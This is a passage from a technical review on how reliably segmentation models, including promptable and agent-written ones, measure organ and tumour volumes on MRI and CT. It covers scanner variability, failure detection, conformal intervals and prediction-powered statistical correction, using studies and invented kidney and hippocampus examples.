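Measurements of hippocampal volume can vary much more between scanners than on a single scanner. In *Benchmarking the Reproducibility of Brain MRI Segmentation Across Scanners and Time*, Kondrateva, Barg and Vasiliev (2025) ran FastSurfer, a task-specific brain model, on 15 scans of one healthy volunteer. In the first five, taken on the same scanner on consecutive days, the left hippocampus measured 4.42 to 4.44 mL, with a standard deviation of 0.01 mL. On scanners at other sites, it measured 4.16 to 4.53 mL, with a standard deviation of 0.10 mL.

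The corresponding coefficients are about 0.6% and 6%. Yearly loss in early Alzheimer's disease can be as small as 1% to 3%, so repeat scans on one scanner might detect it within a year, while switching scanners could hide it. These estimates are rough because they come from one person.

Kondrateva and colleagues also analysed 73 scans of a healthy man taken between the ages of 29 and 46. FastSurfer's estimates of his hippocampal volumes rose slightly over that time, more likely because the scanners changed than because his hippocampi grew. FastSurfer and another program, SynthSeg, gave average volumes for his left hippocampus that differed by about 12%. The paper is inconsistent about which program gave the larger volumes, but either way, switching programs in the middle of a study could produce a change that looks like several years of disease or recovery.

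*HippoMamba* (Lepcha, Martin and colleagues, 2026) tested a hippocampus model on change as well as size, comparing it with FreeSurfer, a long-established program for measuring brain structures, on scans from 138 people. The model's volumes were about 27% smaller, but the two methods ranked people similarly, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was only 0.50 for yearly change in the 111 people with at least two years of follow-up. The average measured loss was 2.05% a year with the model and 0.99% with FreeSurfer. The difference in size cannot explain the gap between these rates, because it was roughly proportional and should mostly cancel in a percentage change. FreeSurfer is also automatic, so the true rate is unknown.

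Short intervals between scans can make yearly rates of change meaningless, because dividing by a small fraction of a year magnifies measurement error. If two scans 0.01 years apart differ by 2% through error alone, the calculated rate is 200% a year. Among eight people scanned 0.01 to 1.94 years apart, one of FreeSurfer's yearly rates reached 728%.

Longer follow-up reduces this problem more than extra scans in between. *The Role of Baseline Total Kidney Volume Growth Rate* describes averaging kidney volume over all usable sequences and fitting a growth curve through several visits. With three equally spaced scans, the middle one has no effect on the slope of a fitted straight line, though it can still show that one of the other two measurements is wrong.

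### Carrying a mask from one visit to the next

Some models use the earlier scan to outline the later one. LesionLocator, the tumour model by Rokuss and colleagues, first calculates how to deform the earlier scan so that it matches the new one. It applies the same deformation to the earlier mask and uses the result as the prompt:

new mask = f(new scan, deformed earlier mask)

Here f is the segmentation network. The user prompts each tumour once, on the first scan. Because few public datasets follow tumours over time, the researchers also trained the model on 2,728 artificial follow-up scans, in which software made tumours grow or shrink at random.

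The paper tested the tracking on 60 patients with melanoma. With the earlier mask as the prompt, 86% of predicted tumour centres were within 25 mm of the true position, and the mean Dice score for those tumours was 0.79. Across all tumours, the mean score was 0.68 with the earlier mask, 0.66 when the model carried forward a box, and 0.64 with a point. The paper does not test how accurately the model measures changes in volume. A Dice score of 0.79 allows a volume error from −35% to +53%, so the model can find the right tumour and still measure its growth inaccurately.

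The main risk is still that the earlier mask biases the later one towards itself. Deforming the earlier mask to fit the new scan reduces this bias only to the extent that the alignment captures the tumour's growth.

This pull also makes repeatability look better than it is. If every second mask ends up 30% of the way back towards the volume of the first, growth of 5% appears as 3.5%. Random differences between the scans also shrink by 30%, which lowers the repeatability coefficient from 8.3% to 5.8%, but the chance of detecting growth does not change. A model that copied the first mask would have a perfect coefficient of 0% and would never detect any growth.

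Training can have the same effect. One stage of HippoMamba's training penalises differences between a person's masks at successive visits, and uses no expert masks to counter the penalty. Lepcha and colleagues left that stage out of the comparison with FreeSurfer described above and tested its predictions of change separately in 182 people. The predictions had a correlation of 0.32 with FreeSurfer, compared with 0.37 for a simple formula based only on the length of follow-up and the number of visits.

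For a study of growth, it is safer to carry forward only the location from the earlier scan, as a point, and have the model outline the structure again. In the melanoma test, this lowered the Dice score by 0.04. Anyone who prefers to use the earlier mask can test whether it pulls the new outline toward the old one by digitally enlarging the kidney in a scan by 5% and checking whether the method recovers the full 5%.

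### Repeat scans for the kidney study

The group could ask 35 patients to return for a second MRI within three weeks. One reader would prompt both scans, without seeing the first mask when prompting the second, and another reader would also prompt the second scan. Comparing the first reader's two volumes would measure repeatability, and including the second reader's volumes would show how much worse the results get when staff change. If the group adopts a new model version during the study, it should use that version and the saved prompts to remeasure every earlier scan.

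With 35 pairs, an estimated error of 3% would have a 95% confidence interval of about 2.4% to 3.9%. With 17 pairs, as in the New York study by Dev and colleagues, the interval would be 2.3% to 4.5%, and the repeatability coefficient could be between 6% and 12%.

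## Finding the scans that went wrong

Repeat scans show how far off a typical volume may be, but not which of the 600 scans in the invented kidney study have badly wrong volumes. Outlining every kidney by hand to find out would defeat the purpose of using a model, so the group needs signals that take little work to obtain and pick out the masks worth redrawing. Every such signal misses some kinds of error.

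### The model's own score

SAM-type models estimate the IoU of each mask they produce, so the simplest check is to look at the masks with the lowest estimates. *Pothole Risk Assessment with Geometrically Grounded Vision Language Models* (2026) compares SAM's estimates with the IoU measured against 126 outlines that people drew on road photographs. The estimates averaged 0.95, the measured IoU averaged 0.78, and the correlation between them was 0.57. Checking the masks with low estimates is therefore useful, but a high estimate is weak evidence that a mask is good. Medical scans look less like SAM's training images than road photographs do, so the estimates may be less accurate for scans.

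The estimate is also a single number for the whole mask, as *Segment Anything with Robust Uncertainty-Accuracy Correlation* (2026) points out. It cannot show that the mask is missing the lower end of a kidney when the rest fits well.

Another option is a separate network that takes the scan and the mask and predicts the Dice score. *Towards Ground-truth-free Evaluation of Any Segmentation in Medical Images* (2024) reports a strong correlation between these predictions and the true scores. Better masks were harder to tell from worse ones when they came from SAM than when they came from MedSAM, because more of MedSAM's masks were obviously poor. The kidney group would have the same difficulty, since most of its corrected masks should be good.

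### Disagreement between masks

If several attempts at the same kidney give different masks, at least some of them are wrong. In *Comparative Benchmarking of Failure Detection Methods in Medical Image Segmentation*, Zenk, Zimmerer and colleagues (2024) compared this kind of disagreement with many other signals of failure on scans of brain tumours, hearts, prostates, lungs with COVID-19 and kidney tumours. They trained five networks per task, computed the Dice score between every pair of the five masks and averaged the ten results. They rejected the scans with the least agreement and measured how good the remaining masks were. The average consistently beat the more elaborate methods.

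Two of the alternatives have weaknesses. Averaging the model's confidence over all voxels gives large organs lower scores, because the uncertain voxels lie along the edge and large organs have more edge. Software that detects unfamiliar images would flag every scan from a new hospital, although the model may segment most of them well.

With a promptable model, the different masks can come from different prompts. *SAM-U* (2023) introduced this for SAM, using several boxes around the same object. The kidney group could replay each reader's saved prompts with small random shifts, which takes no extra reader time. But a model that leaves out a large cyst will probably leave it out every time, so the masks will agree. Masks from a second reader or a different model provide a stronger check, although two models can share a bias.

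Norajitra, Schlett and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Projection Images for Visual Quality Control*, show how much agreement can hide. They ran five networks on the lung MRI scans of 11,190 people in a German population study, and checked 100 scans from each of three levels of disagreement:

| Disagreement between the five networks | Scans with a significant error |
|---|---|
| Highest | 63 of 100 |
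| Middle | 6 of 100 |
| Lowest | 7 of 100 |

The signal identified the worst scans very well. But if 6% to 7% of the other 11,000 or so masks were also wrong, there would be about 700 more faulty masks, and the 100 most suspicious scans would contain fewer than a tenth of all the faulty ones. All five networks were trained on the same 29 outlined scans, which may be why they could produce similar wrong masks. The effect on volume was probably modest here, because 61 of the 76 faulty masks had parts of the left and right lungs swapped, which leaves total lung volume unchanged.

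### Implausible volumes

Volume measurements can also reveal faulty scans. In the study of five MRI sequences by Zhu and colleagues, readers re-examined the images whenever two sequences from the same exam gave kidney volumes that differed by more than 10%. They found 81 faulty sequences out of 545 this way, and excluding them reduced the variation between sequences from 4.6% to 3.2%. Many of the faults, such as duplicated slices, were hard to see in the direction of scanning but visible when the readers viewed the stack from the front or side.

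Such rules miss any error that leaves the volume within the expected range. *Bias in HD-ISS staging introduced by the FreeSurfer cross-sectional stream*, a study of brain volumes in Huntington's disease, gives this as the reason to inspect every segmentation. Very large kidneys are a particular problem because a total volume of 4,000 mL that the model measures as 3,400 mL still looks like that of a severely affected patient.

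Checking for errors in only one direction can bias the whole study. Polycystic kidneys rarely shrink, so the group might remeasure every patient whose kidneys seem to have shrunk. With the growth rates and 3% measurement error from the trial example above, the kidneys of about one patient in five would appear to shrink. If remeasuring removed the error for those patients only, average measured growth would rise from 5% to about 5.9%, because the group would have corrected errors that lowered growth and left those that raised it. The limits for remeasuring should be equally far from the expected value on both sides, such as −10% and +20% a year, and the group should set them before seeing any results.

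### People tend to accept a plausible outline

Checking a picture of every mask is quick. In the German study, five raters judged projections of the lung masks, which are flat pictures of the whole mask from the front and from below. Each picture took about two to three seconds. With colour-coded pictures, the majority verdict caught 88% to 89% of the faulty masks and wrongly rejected at most 4% of the good ones. Among the scans on which the networks agreed most, it caught five of seven faulty masks.

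The raters saw the masks without the scans, so they could notice an odd shape but not a smooth, believable outline in the wrong place. For kidneys, the pictures should show the outline over the scan from three directions. Even then, people would probably miss an edge that is 1 mm off.

Reviewers may also judge outlines by criteria that don't suit volume measurement. *Clinical evaluation of novel deep learning‐based auto‐segmentation software* describes reviewers who passed some outlines with poor scores, and treats missing end slices as acceptable because they are easy to fix. That is reasonable in radiotherapy, where someone will edit the outline anyway, but in a volume study, end slices that nobody adds back make the measured volume too small.

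Seeing a computer's answer also changes people's judgement. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with an AI estimate. In 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%, a wrong AI estimate led them to abandon a correct judgement about whether the share was above 25%. In 29 others, the AI estimate led them to correct a wrong judgement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct wrong AI suggestions when doing so took extra effort. The same may happen when people review segmentations, since redrawing a kidney takes far more effort than clicking "accept".

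Reviewers in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026) edited outlines less often when the software marked them as low in uncertainty, which is sensible only if the marking is right. Rare errors are easy to overlook, according to *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm*, which recommends targeted checks over having an expert inspect everything. In *Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools*, Nealon, Douglas and colleagues tested how well people caught errors in a radiotherapy planning system. Reviewers without training in checking outlines caught none at the approval step.

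The kidney group can test its reviewers by mixing masks with known faults, such as a missing lower end or a 9 mL leak into the liver, into the ones they check and counting how many they catch. It should also have a specialist check a random sample of the masks that no signal flagged. If all 50 masks in a sample are fine, up to about 6% of the unflagged masks could still be bad.

### Coding agents as reviewers

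Instead of people, AI agents can look at the pictures. *Medical Image Segmentation Is Now Just Another Coding Task* (Cao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with four general-purpose coding agents, two from Anthropic and two from OpenAI. The agents first had to write their own segmentation programs for 13 tasks in X-ray, ultrasound, MRI and CT. They had labelled scans and an ordinary processor, but no segmentation software or human help.

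On the nine 2D tasks, the best programs had a mean Dice score of 0.602, 99% of nnU-Net's 0.605. This counts only the best run on each task, and the median run reached 95%. On the four 3D tasks, which are closer to measuring an organ, the best neural networks the agents trained reached 85%. None of the 13 tasks measured whole kidneys.

The agents then inspected pictures of their own masks on new scans and revised them for up to five rounds. Of 12,336 masks, 1,985 improved and 984 got worse. In 14 matched comparisons, Cao and colleagues repeated the review from the same starting masks but gave the agent the true Dice score after each round, without showing it the reference mask. The table compares the results, counting a mask as failed if its Dice score was below 0.5.

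| | Visual checks only | True score supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Failed masks rescued | 30% | 85% |
| Mean Dice score (0.659 before review) | 0.689 | 0.790 |
| Average error in size | 27% | 11% |

Given the true score, the agents outperformed nnU-Net, which scored 0.765 on the same masks. Nobody has the true score for a new scan, so this result shows how much a good quality signal would help, not what agents can do in a hospital today.

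Visual checks failed because the agents could not tell whether a revision had helped. When they changed a mask, they rated the new version higher in 91% of cases, but it was better in only 50%. Extra rounds without the Dice score added almost nothing. The agents also trained their own programs to predict that score. These programs ranked different scans fairly well, with correlations of 0.66 to 0.88, but the correlation fell to 0.25 when they ranked several versions of the same mask.

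An agent could therefore help the kidney group decide which scans a specialist should see first, but it should not approve its own corrections. *MISeg-Agent* (2026) divides the work similarly. Its software highlights suspected errors in nnInteractive's masks and proposes correction points, and the user accepts, moves or rejects each point.

### Calibration

All these signals rank scans from more to less suspicious. To estimate how far off a volume might be, they also have to be calibrated. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the voxels it gives an 80% probability of being kidney really are kidney. SAM's IoU estimates in the pothole study were badly calibrated in a similar sense, averaging 0.17 too high.

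Calibration affects volumes most directly when software adds up the probabilities instead of counting the voxels above a cut-off. A voxel with a probability of 0.8 then counts as 0.8 of a voxel. If a model assigns a probability of 0.8 to 10,000 voxels near the edge of the kidneys, but only 7,000 of them are kidney, the sum is 8,000 and the volume is too high by 1,000 voxels, or 9 mL in the invented study.

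Errors in opposite directions can cancel. If the model also gives 20% to another 10,000 voxels, of which 3,000 are kidney, that sum is 1,000 too low and the total is right. The calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual frequency, which is 0.10 here. The volume bias per voxel can never be larger than this:

|average probability − actual share of kidney voxels| ≤ calibration error

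For these 20,000 voxels, the volume could be off by at most 2,000 voxels, or 18 mL.

Miscalibration shifts the volume when it puts voxels on the wrong side of a 0.5 cut-off. If voxels with a stated probability of 55% are kidney only 40% of the time, the mask includes them all and comes out too large. Even when a model is well calibrated on average, its volume for a particular scan can still be wrong. *CONSIGN* (Viti, Karabelas and Holler, 2025) describes the probabilities from segmentation models as heuristic, and uses the method in the next part to turn a model's varied predictions into sets of whole masks with a guarantee.

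### Conformal prediction, step by step

Conformal prediction uses a model's past errors to put an interval around each new volume. It works with any model and does not require normally distributed errors.

1. Fix the model, the prompting protocol and the cut-off. Collect calibration scans, which are scans with expert volumes that played no part in training or adjusting the model.
2. Calculate the error on each one as a percentage of the model's volume, ignoring the sign.
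3. Sort the errors. In this invented example, ten scans have errors of 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10 and 15%.
4. Choose how often the interval should contain the expert volume, say 80%. Multiply this by the number of scans plus one and round up: 0.8 × 11 = 8.8, which becomes 9. The ninth smallest error is 10%.
5. Give every new volume an interval of ±10%.

For the invented patient with a measured volume of 1,062 mL, the interval is 956 to 1,168 mL. The boundary between Mayo classes 1B and 1C for someone of this age and height is about 993 mL, which falls inside the interval, so the patient could be in either class. This is a good reason to have a specialist outline these kidneys, even if the mask looks fine.

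The "plus one" accounts for the new scan. If that scan resembles the ten calibration scans, its error is equally likely to take any of the 11 places in the combined ranking. The chance that its error is no larger than the ninth-smallest calibration error is therefore at least 9/11, or 82%. A 90% interval needs the tenth-smallest error, which gives ±15%. A 95% interval would need an eleventh error, but there are only ten, and the group would need at least 19 calibration scans to produce one.

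### What the guarantee covers

If α is the share of misses that the group accepts and n is the number of calibration scans, then

1 − α ≤ P(expert volume lies in the interval) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1)

The lower limit holds when the new scans and the calibration scans are exchangeable, meaning roughly that they come from the same mix of patients, scanners and readers. The upper limit also assumes that no two errors are equal.

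The guarantee holds on average over possible sets of calibration scans. With only ten scans, the real coverage of a nominal 80% interval could easily be anywhere from 61% to 96%, depending on which ten the group picked. With 100, the range narrows to about 73% to 86%.

The 90% coverage is also an average over patients. Suppose the intervals contain the expert volume for 95% of patients with moderate disease but only 45% of those with very large kidneys. If one patient in ten has very large kidneys, overall coverage is still exactly 90%. This kind of failure is realistic, since *Deep learning-based segmentation of kidneys and renal cysts on T2-weighted MRI* reports a polycystic kidney model that underestimated the volume in two patients whose cysts alone exceeded 2,800 mL. The group could calibrate separately for patients with very large kidneys, but it would need at least nine of them for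 a 90% interval and far more for a stable one.

Finally, the interval is for the expert's volume, not the true one. If the expert always includes the fat at the centre of the kidney, the intervals will be centred on the wrong volume, but their coverage will still look perfect.

An interval can also meet its coverage guarantee and still be too wide to be useful. *Efficient Conformal Volumetry for Template-Based Segmentation* (Cheung, Veeraraghavan and Balakrishnan, 2026) studied atlas methods, which warp a labelled scan to fit a new one. On one set of chest CT scans, the standard conformal method gave intervals 4,631 mL wide for the change in lung volume between breathing phases, almost the volume of a pair of lungs. Cheung and colleagues narrowed them to 1,222 mL by using the amount of warping to predict a correction factor for each scan, then applying the conformal steps to that factor.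 On brain MRI, the width fell from 159 to 105 mL. Coverage stayed at or above the 90% target in both cases. The gain largely disappeared on the chest scans with a different warping program, so it depends on a signal that predicts the error.

For a promptable model, disagreement between repeated prompts might indicate how difficult a scan is. The group would divide each calibration error by the disagreement on that scan, find the quantile of the results, and multiply that quantile by the disagreement on each new scan. Difficult scans would then get wider intervals.

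### When the new scans are different

Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images*, tested how a change in the mix of tumour types affects the reliability of volume intervals. Their network draws three masks of each brain tumour, one deliberately small, one balanced and one deliberately large, and a conformal step adjusts the interval between the smallest and largest volumes. The intervals were meant to contain the true volume 90% of the time. They did so about 90% of the time for patients like those in the calibration set, where 30% had glioblastoma and 70% had meningioma, a usually benign tumour. When 82% of the new patients had glioblastoma, the figure fell to about 80%.

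Weighted conformal prediction corrects for part of this by giving more weight to calibration scans that resemble the new ones. A simple classifier learns to tell the two sets apart. If it gives a scan a probability p of belonging to the new set, the scan's weight is p / (1 − p). Computing these weights does not require expert outlines of the new scans.

Suppose the kidney group's new patients are sicker, and the calibration scans with errors of 10% and 15% resemble them. Those two scans each get a weight of 3, the other eight each get 1, and the new scan gets 3, for a total of 17. Scans with errors up to 10% now have 11/17 of the weight, or 65%. Including the scan with the 15% error raises this to 14/17, or 82%, so the 80% interval widens from ±10% to ±15%.

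Lambert and colleagues tried the weighting with two classifiers. One used each patient's tumour type, and the other used 64 numbers from inside the segmentation network that summarise the scan. The table shows coverage on the changed mix of patients, with the average interval width in brackets.

| Part of the tumour | Unweighted | Weighted by tumour type | Weighted by the network's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
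| Dead tissue | 80% (6.2 mL) | 90% (13.0 mL) | 89% (12.4 mL) |
| Swelling | 81% (26.2 mL) | 90% (39.7 mL) | 86% (32.9 mL) |
| Part that takes up contrast dye | 81% (7.0 mL) | 87% (9.0 mL) | 86% (8.6 mL) |

The method recovered most of the lost coverage but widened the intervals. It fails when the change is large. If the classifier can always distinguish the new scans from the old ones, p approaches 1 and the weights grow without limit. A new scanner whose images look unlike any in the calibration set would cause this problem, and the group would then need expert volumes from that scanner.

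### Intervals for ratios

Some biomarkers, such as the share of a tumour that is dead, are ratios of two volumes, so an error in either volume affects the result. *CARE* (Li, Popordanoska and colleagues, 2026) calculates an interval for such ratios from two parts. The first reflects chance variation within the scan. The second, which was much wider, reflects miscalibration and is estimated from the volume errors on scans with expert masks.

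The intervals were meant to contain the expert ratio in 68% of brain tumour scans, and they contained it in 76% to 94%, depending on the network. Intervals based on the spread between several networks' predictions contained it in only 6% to 8%. Disagreement between networks can therefore be a good way to rank scans but a very poor measure of the size of the error.

For one 3D network, the average interval width was 0.49 for small tumours, 0.21 for medium ones and 0.12 for large ones, where the dead share can range from 0 to 1. Li and colleagues propose sending a case to an expert when its interval crosses a treatment threshold. With a threshold of 0.25, for example, a medium tumour with a measured share of 0.20 and an interval from about 0.10 to 0.30 would need a review. Most small tumours would go to the expert because their intervals cover about half the scale. With a 68% target, nearly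 one interval in three can still miss the true value, and a change of scanner can also make the intervals invalid.

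## Using the measured volumes in a statistical analysis

An interval around one volume helps a doctor decide about one patient. A study combines hundreds of volumes in an average or a regression, and standard statistical software treats each one as exact. How much the measurement errors distort the results depends on the type of error and on whether the volume is the outcome or a predictor. It is the outcome when researchers compare kidney growth between two treatments, and a predictor when they ask whether faster growth goes with a faster loss of kidney function.

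### Random error in an outcome and in a predictor

Random error in an outcome leaves the estimated difference between groups correct on average but makes it less precise. If true hippocampal volumes have a standard deviation of 0.45 mL and each measurement adds a random error of 0.2 mL, the measured volumes have a standard deviation of √(0.45² + 0.2²) = 0.49 mL. Confidence intervals become 9% wider, and a study needs 20% more people to compensate. Precision fell more for kidney growth in the trial example because the measurement error was larger than the true variation.

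Random error in a predictor also weakens its estimated effect, which statisticians call attenuation:

measured effect = true effect × σ²(true) / (σ²(true) + σ²(error))

The fraction is the ICC, provided the ICC comes from patients as varied as those in the study.

In the earlier ICC example with the widest range of kidney volumes, true variance was 0.995 of the total, so the regression slope would shrink negligibly. Yearly growth is a much less reliable predictor. In the trial example, its true variance is 16 and its error variance is 18, so the fraction is 16/34, or 0.47. If each extra percentage point of growth really reduced a patient's filtering capacity by 0.45 mL/min a year, the regression would estimate a reduction of about 0.21 mL/min a year.

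Adding other predictors can make the attenuation worse. If age and Mayo class explain half of the true variation in growth, the remaining true variance is only 8 while the error variance is still 18, and the fraction falls to 8/26, or 0.31.

The same weakness affects adjustment for a volume. If two hospitals' patients differed by 2 points in true average growth, that alone would make their yearly loss of filtering capacity differ by 0.9 mL/min. Adjusting for measured growth would remove only 47% of that gap, and the remaining 0.48 mL/min would look like a difference in the quality of care.

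Trials that enrol patients by measured volume have a related problem, because high measurements are partly due to measurement error. In a group with an average of 1,000 mL, a true standard deviation of 250 mL and an error of 50 mL, patients who measure 1,300 mL have true volumes of about 1,288 mL on average. If their kidneys then grow by 5%, the next scan will show about 1,353 mL, an apparent growth of 4.1%. Using a separate scan after enrolment as the baseline avoids this.

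A consistent error in a predictor can exaggerate its effect instead. The model by Koukoutegos and colleagues measured 12% less kidney growth than the specialist did. If it underestimated growth by 12% for every patient, a regression on its measurements would overstate the effect of each percentage point of growth by 14%.

### Errors that follow the disease

Consider a study that compares the hippocampus in people with Alzheimer's disease and healthy controls. In this invented example, the true volumes average 2.5 mL in patients and 3.0 mL in controls, and the model's volume is on average 0.6 times the true volume plus 1.2 mL. The model's averages are then

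patients: 0.6 × 2.5 + 1.2 = 2.7 mL
controls: 0.6 × 3.0 + 1.2 = 3.0 mL

The measured difference between patients and controls is 0.3 mL instead of 0.5 mL, because the model is right on average for controls but 0.2 mL too high for patients. Someone who tested it only on healthy people would find no bias. This is differential error, because the size of the error depends on whether the person has the disease.

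The difference between the groups might still be statistically significant, because the model shrinks the variation within each group as well as the difference between them. But the measured difference would be too small, so a drug that preserved 0.05 mL of hippocampus would appear to preserve 0.03 mL.

An average error of 0.2 mL in patients, with none in controls, can do more than shrink a difference:

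| Result | True difference (controls minus patients) | Error in patients | Measured difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakened | 0.5 mL | +0.2 mL | 0.3 mL |
| Hidden | 0.2 mL | +0.2 mL | 0 |
| Created | 0 | −0.2 mL | 0.2 mL |
| Reversed | 0.1 mL | +0.2 mL | −0.1 mL |

Good accuracy does not rule these errors out. In *Do We Really Even Need Data?*, Salerno, Hoffman and colleagues (2025) simulated an outcome that was the sum of ten variables plus noise. A model given nine of the variables predicted the outcome well, but its predictions were almost unrelated to the tenth, which affected the outcome as much as each of the others. A segmentation model that fills in a faint edge with a typical hippocampal shape may similarly miss the disease's effect on volume.

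Salerno and colleagues use body mass index as their real example. It closely tracks body fat measured with an X-ray scan but has different errors in men and women. When they defined obesity by body mass index instead of the scan, the estimated effects of age, sex and race changed in size, and some changed direction.

### A race difference that vanished from brain scans

Danaee, Niethammer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Demographic Bias in Brain MRI Segmentation*, showed that segmentation can remove a group difference from real data. They studied the nucleus accumbens, which has a volume of about 0.65 mL on each side of the brain, in healthy adults aged 22 to 35. A neuroanatomist had outlined it by hand on every scan.

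The researchers tested three neural networks (nnU-Net, UNesT and CoTr) and ANTs, an atlas method. They deliberately biased the training by making four versions of each, with each version using scans from only one group: Black women, Black men, white women or white men. Each network version used 30 to 33 scans, and each ANTs version used 10. All 16 versions outlined the structure in 78 other people, about 20 from each group. None of the models was promptable.

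The manual volumes differed by both race and sex, and on the test scans the race difference was about twice as large. With the models' volumes, the sex difference remained statistically significant in 28 of 32 combinations of model, training group and side of the brain. The race difference remained significant in only one, the left side with the CoTr network trained on Black women.

The usual accuracy checks would have revealed little wrong with nnU-Net. Its Dice scores were about 0.86 and did not change significantly when it was trained on people of the same race as the test subject. On the right side, its average volumes were only 2% to 6% below the manual average. But all 16 versions produced volumes that varied less between people than the manual ones did. This fits the hippocampus example, where the model pulls unusual volumes towards a typical value, although some of the extra variation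 in the manual volumes may be the neuroanatomist's random error.

This result is limited because there were only about 20 test subjects per group, so a difference can lose statistical significance without falling to zero, and because the training sets were far less balanced than most real ones. Danaee and colleagues found that UNesT's accuracy was highest and most even across groups when it was trained on 120 scans, 30 from each group. ANTs, however, became less even across groups with a larger balanced set of atlases. Balanced training data may therefore help, but the only direct check on a group difference is to measure the volumes by hand in some people from each group.

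### Correcting the averages with a reference subset

Those hand measurements can also correct the result. Prediction-powered inference, a method from 2023, combines a large number of model volumes with a reference subset, a random sample of the study's scans that experts also measure. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, give the estimate of an average as

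corrected average = average model volume + average of (expert volume − model volume)

The first average comes from the many scans without an expert measurement, and the second from the reference subset. Some versions use all the scans for the first average, which makes almost no difference when the subset is small.

In the hippocampus example, the expert volumes would be about 0.2 mL below the model's in the patients' subset and would match the model's in the controls' subset. The corrected averages are 2.7 − 0.2 = 2.5 mL for patients and 3.0 + 0 = 3.0 mL for controls, which restores the true difference of 0.5 mL. The group has to calculate the correction separately for patients and controls, because a single pooled correction would subtract 0.1 mL from both averages and leave the difference at 0.3 mL.

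The remaining uncertainty has two parts. The formula in Chen, Guo and Li (2026), *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, is

variance = σ²(model volumes) / N + σ²(expert − model) / n

Here N is the number of scans that only the model measured, and n is the size of the reference subset. Suppose that each group has N = 1,000 and n = 50. True volumes have a standard deviation of 0.45 mL, and the differences between expert and model have a standard deviation of 0.2 mL. The model compresses the variation, so its volumes have a standard deviation of about 0.28 mL. The standard error in each group is √(0.28²/1,000 + 0.2²/50), or about 0.030 mL. The 50 expert volumes alone would give 0.45/√50, or 0.064 mL.

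This table shows what each analysis would find if every average came out as expected:

| Analysis | Patients | Controls | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 model volumes per group, treated as true | 2.7 mL | 3.0 mL | 0.3 mL | 0.28 to 0.32 mL |
| 50 expert volumes per group | 2.5 mL | 3.0 mL | 0.5 mL | 0.32 to 0.68 mL |
| Both, with the correction | 2.5 mL | 3.0 mL | 0.5 mL | 0.42 to 0.58 mL |

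The first analysis has the narrowest interval, but that interval excludes the true difference. The correction gives about the same precision as 230 expert measurements per group.

Most of the remaining error comes from the reference subset, so the group should put any extra effort into expert measurements. Ten times as many model volumes would lower the standard error only from 0.030 to 0.028 mL, while 50 more expert volumes would lower it to 0.022 mL. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, the gains from adding model-only cases levelled off at 10 to 20 per expert-measured case.

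Chen and colleagues give a rule of thumb for planning. When many cases are measured only by the model, the number of expert measurements needed falls by a fraction roughly equal to the squared correlation between the model's values and the expert's. They tested their planning formulas on three datasets. For blood pressure, the squared correlation was about 0.25, and the number needed fell from 187 to between 142 and 149. For melanoma, the number fell only from 1,334 to 1,296, although the classifier separated cancers from harmless moles reasonably well (AUC 0.83). Melanoma was so rare that the squared correlation stayed below 0.05.

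A study of growth depends on the correlation between the model's changes and the expert's changes, which can be much lower than the correlation between single volumes. Lepcha and colleagues' hippocampus model had a correlation with FreeSurfer of 0.78 for size and 0.50 for yearly change. If FreeSurfer's measurements were used as the expert's, the rule would give a saving of about 61% in a study of size but only 25% in a study of change.

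### What the reference subset has to satisfy

The subset is best chosen at random, because the correction assumes that the model's errors there are typical of its errors elsewhere. This assumption can fail if the expert mainly gets scans that looked doubtful, which a group may choose because they need redrawing anyway. Suppose that 30 of 300 kidney scans are doubtful and the model's volumes for them average 200 mL too low, while the other 270 average 10 mL too low. The average shortfall across all 300 scans is 29 mL. If a specialist outlines all 30 doubtful scans and 30 of the rest, a simple average of the errors gives 105 mL, which would overcorrect the volumes. Weighting each type of scan by its share of the study gives the correct figure, 0.1 × 200 + 0.9 × 10 = 29 mL. Unequal selection is therefore acceptable if the group knows each scan's chance of selection and uses it in the analysis.

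Selection that depends on the unknown true volume is much harder to correct for. Song and colleagues tested this with data on house prices by making expensive homes 2, 5 or 10 times as likely to enter the subset. Every method gave biased results, including an analysis of the subset alone. In a kidney study, this kind of selection could occur if the specialist skipped the largest kidneys because they take longest to trace.

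The correction needs scans that the model wasn't trained on. A model fits its training scans better than new ones, so its errors on them are too small and lead to too small a correction. In another test with the house prices, Song and colleagues trained a model on 2,000 homes and reused 1,000 of them as the subset for the correction. For three of the four quantities they estimated, 90% confidence intervals contained the true value only about half the time. With separate data, coverage was close to 90%. The effect was small when the reused homes made up only 4% of the training data. Fine-tuning a network on 60 of a study's own scans and then using those scans for the correction would be close to the worst case.

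Choosing a model or a cut-off by its results on the subset also counts as training, and using reference prompts there effectively does too. The study's readers should prompt the subset without knowing which scans are in it.

If there are too few expert masks to divide, the group can use cross-fitting. It trains five networks, each on four-fifths of the expert-measured scans, and measures each network's errors on the remaining fifth. Song and colleagues found that this narrowed the intervals when the predictions were strong. With weaker predictions, the intervals were about as wide as those from the expert measurements alone, and sometimes wider.

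The formulas rely on large-sample approximations, so every group needs enough expert-measured scans. Chen and colleagues found the formulas least reliable with fewer than about 20 to 25 expert measurements. In the hippocampus example, ten expert measurements per group would give a standard error of about 0.064 mL, the same as using the 50 expert volumes alone.

Rare failures require larger subsets. If 1% of masks are badly wrong, a subset of 50 scans has a 60% chance of containing none of them, and neither the correction nor its standard error will then reflect them. This is another reason to sample the doubtful scans at a higher rate and give them less weight afterwards.

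### Which corrections hold up

Statisticians have debated how best to combine the two sources of data. PostPI, an early method from 2020, uses the subset to learn how the true values relate to the predicted ones, then applies that relationship to everyone else. Gronsbell, Gao and colleagues (2026) report in *Another look at statistical inference with machine learning-imputed data* that PostPI is valid only under strict assumptions, one of which is that the model captures the true relationship between the outcome and the variables it uses. Salerno and colleagues describe a later extension that relaxes these assumptions.

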